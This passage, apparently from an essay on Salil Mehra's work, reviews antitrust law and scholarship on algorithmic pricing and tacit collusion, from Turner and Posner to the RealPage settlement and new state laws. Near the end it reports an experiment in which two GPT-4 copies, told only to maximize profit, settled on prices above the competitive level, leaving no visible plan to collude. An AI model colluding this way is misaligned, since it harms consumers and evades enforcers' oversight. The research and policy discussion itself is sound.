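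Courts sided with Turner. In *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe* (1988), a federal appeals court called such pricing undesirable but treated it as lawful, because courts can hardly devise a remedy for it. Posner himself, by then an appeals judge, wrote in a 2015 case about text-message prices that tacit collusion does not violate Section 1.

Many economists' views are closer to the younger Posner's. *Communication among Competitors*, by University of Chicago economists, supports the ban on outright price fixing but objects to judging other communication between firms by whether it fits some definition of "agreement".

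Pricing software weakens one of the reasons for following Turner. Ballard and Naik point out in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence And Joint Conduct* that the law tolerates interdependent pricing on the unspoken assumption that it tends to collapse without an agreement. If software makes such pricing last, tolerating it costs consumers more.

Scholars still disagree about whether the gap exists. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington agrees with Mehra that programs that learn to collude without human help do not violate Section 1, and he suggests a way to make such collusion unlawful. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that existing law already covers various forms of it. Sethi contends that an unlawful agreement does not require collective decision-making, nonpublic information or shared intent, and that courts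 that require them defeat the antitrust laws' purpose of protecting consumers.

Sethi makes a serious case for how judges ought to read the statute, but Mehra more accurately describes how they had read it by 2016. A company's lawyers would have given the same advice.

### Looking for intent in a machine

Mehra also worries about markets where sellers do need an agreement. In many markets, each seller does best by cheating whatever the others do, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Prices will stay high there only if the sellers collude explicitly, which is illegal but has to be proved.

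Courts and enforcers usually look for intent and a "meeting of the minds". Mehra argues that these tests assume human sellers. In *Coming to a Mall Near You*, a short summary for Temple in 2014, he writes, for example, that software does not need to leave a trail of emails between sales and marketing staff and does not fear prison. Enforcers also try to make conspirators distrust one another, most famously by letting the first to confess escape prosecution. Companies that have replaced managers with software have fewer nervous managers for this tactic to work on.

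This is the weaker half of his case. Somebody still chooses the software, sets its goals and can go to prison for using it to carry out a cartel, as the 2015 poster prosecution showed. A company's code, settings and price logs may also be clearer evidence of its intent than a salesperson's memory of a meeting.

The difficulty is greater with software that learns. If a manager tells a program only to maximize profit, and the program learns that matching a rival's price increases is profitable, even complete records may contain no plan to collude. Investigators would then have trouble finding anyone who intended the result, even if they knew exactly how it happened.

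### The remedies and the FTC proposal

In *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller*, Mehra considers several remedies and finds that all would be hard to reconcile with current antitrust law. The most direct would be to adopt Posner's old position and punish interdependent pricing without an agreement. But courts have followed Turner for decades, and they would still have to answer his question about what a judge should order the firms to do.

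Another option is to judge pricing software case by case under the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Mehra expects this to produce uncertainty and erratic results, because the technology changes quickly and judges would assess it after the fact. The same programs that might keep prices high also reduce the cost of sales and market research, and may give customers better service.

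Mehra therefore suggests "competition by design", in which regulators and industry would work out in advance how pricing software should behave. This might answer Turner's objection better than his summaries of the article indicate. A judge can't sensibly order a shopkeeper to ignore a rival's price, but a regulator could forbid a program to use that price and could check the code. The drawback is that the program also couldn't use rivals' prices to undercut them.

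Mehra proposed the FTC as the regulator, calling this a "feasible second-best". The FTC was already studying how companies collect and process consumer data, mainly out of concern about disclosure and discrimination. Mehra suggested widening this work to include price coordination, which should be cheaper than starting afresh. The FTC also has a legal advantage over the Justice Department, because the statute it enforces bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements.

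The privacy work is an odd starting point, though, because privacy rules mostly concern what sellers know about buyers. Sellers who coordinate prices need information about each other, and much of it is on public websites. A company could follow every privacy rule and still match its rival's price within seconds. The FTC's structure has the same mismatch, since the office it opened in April 2015 to study algorithms, among other things, was placed in the consumer protection bureau rather than the competition bureau.

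Courts might also object. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against four makers of gasoline additives that had announced price increases in advance and used similar pricing terms, but had not agreed to do so. The court wanted evidence of anticompetitive intent, or at least of the absence of a legitimate business reason. A company that uses pricing software can nearly always give such a reason, and looking for intent would bring back the problem Mehra was trying to avoid.

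In 2023 the FTC tested its power under the ban on unfair methods of competition by accusing Amazon of using an algorithm to raise prices where it predicted that other stores would follow. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms*, notes the concern that such cases will discourage useful software, and proposes a duty of care for companies that use it. Such a duty, like Mehra's competition by design, would give companies a reason to check how their software behaves before anyone sues.

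MacKay and Weinstein would instead regulate when and how firms may set prices. Limiting how often a firm could change its price would address their concern that one firm can reprice much faster than the rest. It would do less to prevent the collusion that worried Mehra. Even the very impatient sellers in the worked example could keep their price high with a detection lag of about 11 months, so a one-week wait between price changes would not break up their arrangement.

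## Mehra's views on algorithmic pricing since the first prosecution

Mehra's robo-seller argument was only a theory until April 2015, when the US Justice Department charged a man with fixing the prices of posters on Amazon. Over the next five years, Mehra grew more cautious about prosecuting sellers who use pricing software and more worried about price discrimination, or charging buyers different prices according to what each is willing to pay. Courts and state legislatures have meanwhile concentrated on software that several competitors share, which was not his original concern.

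### The poster cartel

David Topkins sold posters through Amazon Marketplace, where outside sellers set their own prices. He and some competing sellers agreed on the prices of certain posters and carried out the agreement with ordinary commercial software, which collected rivals' prices and applied each seller's rules. Topkins wrote code that made the software set prices as agreed.

A seller might normally tell a pricing program to charge a cent less than the cheapest rival. Two conspirators could instead tell their programs to match each other's prices and undercut only outsiders. They would then rarely need to discuss prices again.

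Topkins pleaded guilty and paid a $20,000 fine but did not go to prison (Sutton, Donahue and colleagues, 2024, *Competitive Implications of Pricing Algorithms Under the United States Antitrust Laws*). Trod, another seller in the cartel, pleaded guilty in 2016, and one of its part owners got six months in prison in 2019. Prosecutors did not charge Amazon, which took a fee on each sale but let the sellers set their prices.

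In his 2016 article on the case, Mehra noted that prosecutors had pursued similar agreements before, including one in the 1990s between airlines that used cruder tools to coordinate fares. He later called the poster prosecutions "easy cases" because a cartel already existed and only used software to carry out its agreement. The case therefore did not test his main worry, that software would keep prices high without any agreement. It also lends little support to his proposal for "competition by design", because Topkins was already breaking the law and a design standard for pricing software would probably not have stopped him.

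The article ends with a harder case, in which passengers sued Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick. They argued that Uber's drivers had agreed to charge the fares set by the app instead of competing. On this theory, Uber ran a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, a cartel organized through separate deals between one central firm and each of several competitors. The passengers also argued that Kalanick had conspired directly with the other drivers, since he sometimes drove for Uber himself. Mehra thought it ironic that meeting the agreement requirement might depend on whether Kalanick had driven for Uber, because this was the kind of formalism that Posner had complained about in the 1960s.

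A judge let the suit go ahead in 2016, but it went to private arbitration, which Uber won in 2020. No court decided whether fares set by an app amount to price fixing.

### Why Mehra opposed a rush to prosecute

By 2017, regulators were talking more aggressively about algorithms. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, had warned companies that they could not hide behind a computer program. Mehra (2017) replied that a rush to prosecute would be a mistake. He relied on the error-cost framework, a way of judging an antitrust rule by the harm from punishing good conduct plus the harm from missing bad conduct.

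Mehra thought that punishing good conduct could be very harmful in algorithmic pricing. Besides cutting costs, pricing software matches supply to demand more closely, and some markets would not exist without it. His main example was Uber. Economists from Oxford and Chicago, working with experts at Uber, had estimated that in 2015 it gave riders in four US cities $2.9 billion of consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay. The nationwide estimate for that year was $6.8 billion.

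Economists usually have to guess at the first of these amounts. Uber's "surge pricing" multiplies fares at busy times, and the company recorded who accepted and who declined similar rides at different multiples. The economists could use these records to estimate how many rides people would take at each price.

The study calls for some caution because Uber supplied the data and stood to gain from a favorable result. But even a perfect estimate would not have settled the lawsuit. Suppose a rider would pay up to $20 for a trip and Uber charges $12, so the rider's surplus is $8. If drivers who competed on price would have charged $10, the common fare costs that rider an extra $2, even though the rider is still better off than without Uber. Mehra had nearly made this point a year earlier, when he wrote that Uber might have to answer the argument that a less restrictive arrangement could have produced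 the same benefits. The 2017 article doesn't discuss that argument.

Mehra's partial answer was that Uber had created a market, whereas the ringleader in earlier hub-and-spoke cases, such as the one over Apple's e-books, had changed existing business relationships. That makes it harder to say what fares would have been without the common price, but the question is still meaningful because an app could match riders with drivers and let the drivers set their own fares.

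His more original suggestion was to give antitrust agencies access to the data that robo-sellers collect. People disagree about whether it is worse to punish the innocent or to miss the guilty, but better data should reduce both errors. Suppose 110 sellers use pricing software and 10 of them collude. If investigators catch 80 percent of the colluders and wrongly accuse 20 percent of the rest, they accuse 8 guilty sellers and 20 innocent ones. If better data changed those rates to 90 and 5 percent, they would accuse 9 guilty sellers and 5 innocent ones.

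Uber's records are good evidence of what riders will pay, but to judge whether collusion has raised the price, investigators would also need cost data and some estimate of the competitive price. Mehra wanted the agencies to work out access to data with the companies and others affected, but colluding companies have little reason to cooperate.

### A change of mind about price discrimination

In the 2017 article, Mehra also called increased price discrimination one of the "quite dubious subjects for antitrust enforcement". Eighteen months later, at an FTC hearing, he asked the agency to watch for it.

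The transcript of that hearing, the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), records several new arguments. Technology companies often say that competition is "a click away". Mehra answered that after the poster case, price fixing might be a click away too. He compared the danger with unauthorized copying of music and other works, where a change in technology had weakened people's sense that they were doing wrong. He also told the FTC that platforms match buyers and sellers inside a "black box", so the agency might need to compel companies to disclose their prices and sales. This was a firmer approach than the dialogue he had recommended in 2017.

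His most practical suggestion was about mergers. Agencies measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms score 2,500, and if two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750. Mehra said that if software lets firms coordinate in less concentrated markets than before, agencies could object to mergers at lower scores without any change in the law. He left open whether software does this, which he called an empirical question. A big advantage over prosecuting tacit collusion is that an agency reviewing a merger has to predict the merger's effect on competition but doesn't have to prove an agreement.

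On price discrimination he offered a scenario. Collecting personal data raises a seller's costs, and if rivals can't get similar data, the seller may be able to raise its average price by more. Consumers lose while the seller still profits. Mehra called the condition about rivals "a big if", and wanted the FTC to try existing law before asking for new law. (The transcript has him saying that existing law covers "price fixing" that lessens competition or tends to create a monopoly. Those are the words of the US statute on price discrimination, so that is almost certainly what he meant.)

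### When colluding pays better than cheating

Mehra (2020) took the argument much further in *Price Discrimination-Driven Algorithmic Collusion*, published in a Stanford law journal in 2021. The article argues that individual pricing can make a cartel stable, which antitrust scholars had thought impossible.

A simple example shows where the extra profit comes from. Three riders would pay at most $10, $20 and $30 for a trip that costs $5 to provide. If the platform must charge everyone the same fare, its most profitable choice is $20, which attracts two riders and yields a $30 profit. If it can charge each rider their maximum, it carries all three and makes $45. The rider who would pay only $10 now gets a trip, which is one reason economists don't always object to price discrimination, but the riders keep none of the surplus.

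Mehra then argues that if colluding sellers gain enough from individual pricing, they may no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. The profits below are illustrative and do not come from his article. In each pair, A's profit comes first.

| What the sellers do | Same price for every customer | Platform sets individual prices |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep colluding | 10, 10 | 16, 16 |
| A undercuts, B keeps colluding | 15, 2 | 15, 2 |
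| Both undercut | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

When the firms charge every customer the same price, A earns more by undercutting B, no matter what B does. With individual prices for each customer, A earns 16 by colluding with B and only 15 by undercutting, so A has no reason to cheat as long as B doesn't.

Mehra describes the result as a coordination game with "a single, rational choice", which is to keep colluding. That is too strong for this example. If A expects B to undercut, A earns 5 by undercutting too and only 2 by keeping its price high, so a price war is also stable. A should collude only if it thinks there is at least a 75 percent chance that B will. If colluding earned each seller 24, a 25 percent chance would be enough. Bigger gains from collusion therefore make it more likely, but not the only rational choice. A platform that sets everyone's price may still solve the coordination problem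 in practice, because the sellers start at the high price and each can expect the others to stay there.

The example also assumes that a cheat earns no more than before. If A could take the customer data with it, it could slightly undercut the platform's individual price for every customer and win nearly all of the 32 that the two sellers had been earning together, which would make cheating profitable again. The argument works best where sellers who leave a platform lose both its data and its customers, as a driver who leaves a ride-sharing app does.

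This fits the second of Mehra's three proposals, to give priority to price-discriminating platforms that make it hard for participants to switch. The proposal includes closer review of mergers between companies whose combined data would show more precisely what consumers will pay. Mehra also wanted to revive some enforcement against price discrimination, and he wanted antitrust scholars and agencies to consider this kind of collusion as they rethink vertical restraints, the limits that firms put on their suppliers and distributors.

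Reviving enforcement would not help much with ride-sharing. The main statute, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, covers goods and not services such as taxi rides, and it mainly protects businesses that compete with a favored buyer. Mehra noted that the FTC had not brought a complaint under the Act this century. It has since brought two, against the alcohol distributor Southern Glazer's in December 2024 and PepsiCo in January 2025, though it dropped the second within months. Both complaints alleged that a supplier favored large retailers over small ones.

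Legislators have bypassed the problem by writing new laws. Hepner (2026), a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, told a Senate committee that lawmakers in dozens of jurisdictions had introduced bills on "surveillance pricing", which means using people's private information to target them with different prices. According to Sherry, Mehra discussed both surveillance pricing and algorithmic collusion in his 2024 prize lecture at Temple.

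### Shared software in court

In February 2024 Mehra returned to the agreement requirement in *Pricing Algorithms in Antitrust's Sights?*, an article published online by PYMNTS. It opens with a scenario in which competing firms each independently hand their pricing to an algorithm, and the algorithms converge on higher prices and lower output. Scholars had feared that this would fall into a longstanding gap in antitrust law, and Mehra thought they were "probably" right.

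Most lawsuits since the first prosecution have involved competitors that use the same vendor's software, with the vendor doing much of the coordinating. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, points out that people use "algorithmic collusion" for several things, including both this arrangement and separate programs that learn to avoid competing. The shared-vendor arrangement looks far more like an ordinary cartel.

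The leading example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, Fisher (2026) reads the Justice Department's complaint as describing an "algorithmic cartel manager". Landlords could reject a recommended rent, but RealPage allegedly made doing so slow and difficult, and encouraged them to accept recommendations automatically.

Tenants had sued too, and a federal court let their case proceed. According to Sutton and colleagues, the court found it most persuasive that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage would require the same from competitors. The tenants relied on a 1939 Supreme Court case in which a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and the distributors then imposed the requested restrictions. The Court inferred a conspiracy without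 proof that the distributors had discussed it.

Las Vegas hotel guests were less successful in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. In August 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that competing hotels did not violate Section 1 by each licensing the same pricing software. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another, so the judges ruled only on the licenses. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) attributes the difference between the hotel and rent cases mainly to the fact that the hotel software did not pool competitors' private information. In *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* (2026), Bershteyn, Kreiner and colleagues consider 2025 a good year in court for software companies and their customers.

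*Gibson* supports Mehra's description of the law, since even competitors who choose the same software may not have agreed on anything. It also fits the cautious side of his work. In an undated guest commentary posted by Temple Law, he warned Philadelphia's City Council not to rush to ban rent-pricing software, which he thought could make affordable housing easier to get if landlords used it properly. The effect depends on the program, which might cut the rent on flats that would otherwise stand empty, or might equally recommend leaving some flats empty because that is more profitable.

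The Justice Department's November 2025 proposed settlement with RealPage would regulate exactly that. It would bar RealPage from using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. According to Duane Morris' *RealPage Settlement Shows DOJ Not Treating Algorithmic Pricing as Inherently Illegal* (2025), the principle is that firms may use analytical software as long as they decide their own prices and do not rely on rivals' confidential, current information. This is probably the closest that US enforcers have come to competition by design, although Mehra had wanted regulators to set the rules before anyone sued.

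States have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has prohibited landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyze information from several landlords, even public information, as Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains. RealPage is challenging the law on free speech and due process grounds. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent action.

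Critics of these lawsuits make a newer version of Mehra's 2017 argument. Truth on the Market's *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements* (2025) quotes the objection that a cartel needs some way to force its members to keep to the price, and that the courts in the rent cases had not identified one. Mehra's 2020 article suggests a possible reply, that nobody has to be forced if sharing the software earns each landlord more than undercutting would. Someone would still have to show that sharing is more profitable in a real rental market.

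### Programs that learn separately

None of these measures deals well with the situation Mehra began with, in which each seller runs its own program. AB 325 defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use, and RealPage's settlement is about pooled data. If two petrol stations bought different programs that learned to follow each other's posted prices, neither the law nor the settlement would apply.

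Experiments suggest that software can learn to do this. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices, sales and profits, and its own notes. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each unit cost $1 to supply. Competing sellers would have charged about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms about $1.93.

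The copies settled on prices above $1.47. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings in more sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. An investigator reading either set of instructions would find no plan to collude, which is the difficulty Mehra had predicted. The experiment is less informative about real markets, where there may be more sellers and new ones can enter.

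Miklos-Thal and Tucker (2024), in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, report that better demand forecasts may make collusive high prices harder to sustain, because a seller who can predict a busy week knows when undercutting rivals will be most profitable. The two are more concerned about programs that peg a seller's price to a competitor's. Mehra's early papers treated faster detection and better data as both making collusion easier, and this research gives a reason to consider their effects separately.

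Sethi, who thinks existing law covers such collusion, argues that judges came to tolerate tacit collusion because of assumptions about human sellers that do not hold for algorithms. Mehra made much the same point about those assumptions in 2013, but looked to regulators for a remedy. Relying on existing law looks harder after *Gibson*, although the Ninth Circuit was not dealing with programs that had learned to collude.

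Economists are also working on rules that would make collusion unprofitable for pricing programs, so nobody would have to prove an agreement. In *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, Banerjee (2023) designed one for both online platforms and direct sales. It intervenes only when sellers depart from the intended behavior, so in theory it costs nothing while they comply. A platform such as Amazon could build such a rule into its marketplace, but it earns a percentage of each sale, so it may not want lower prices.
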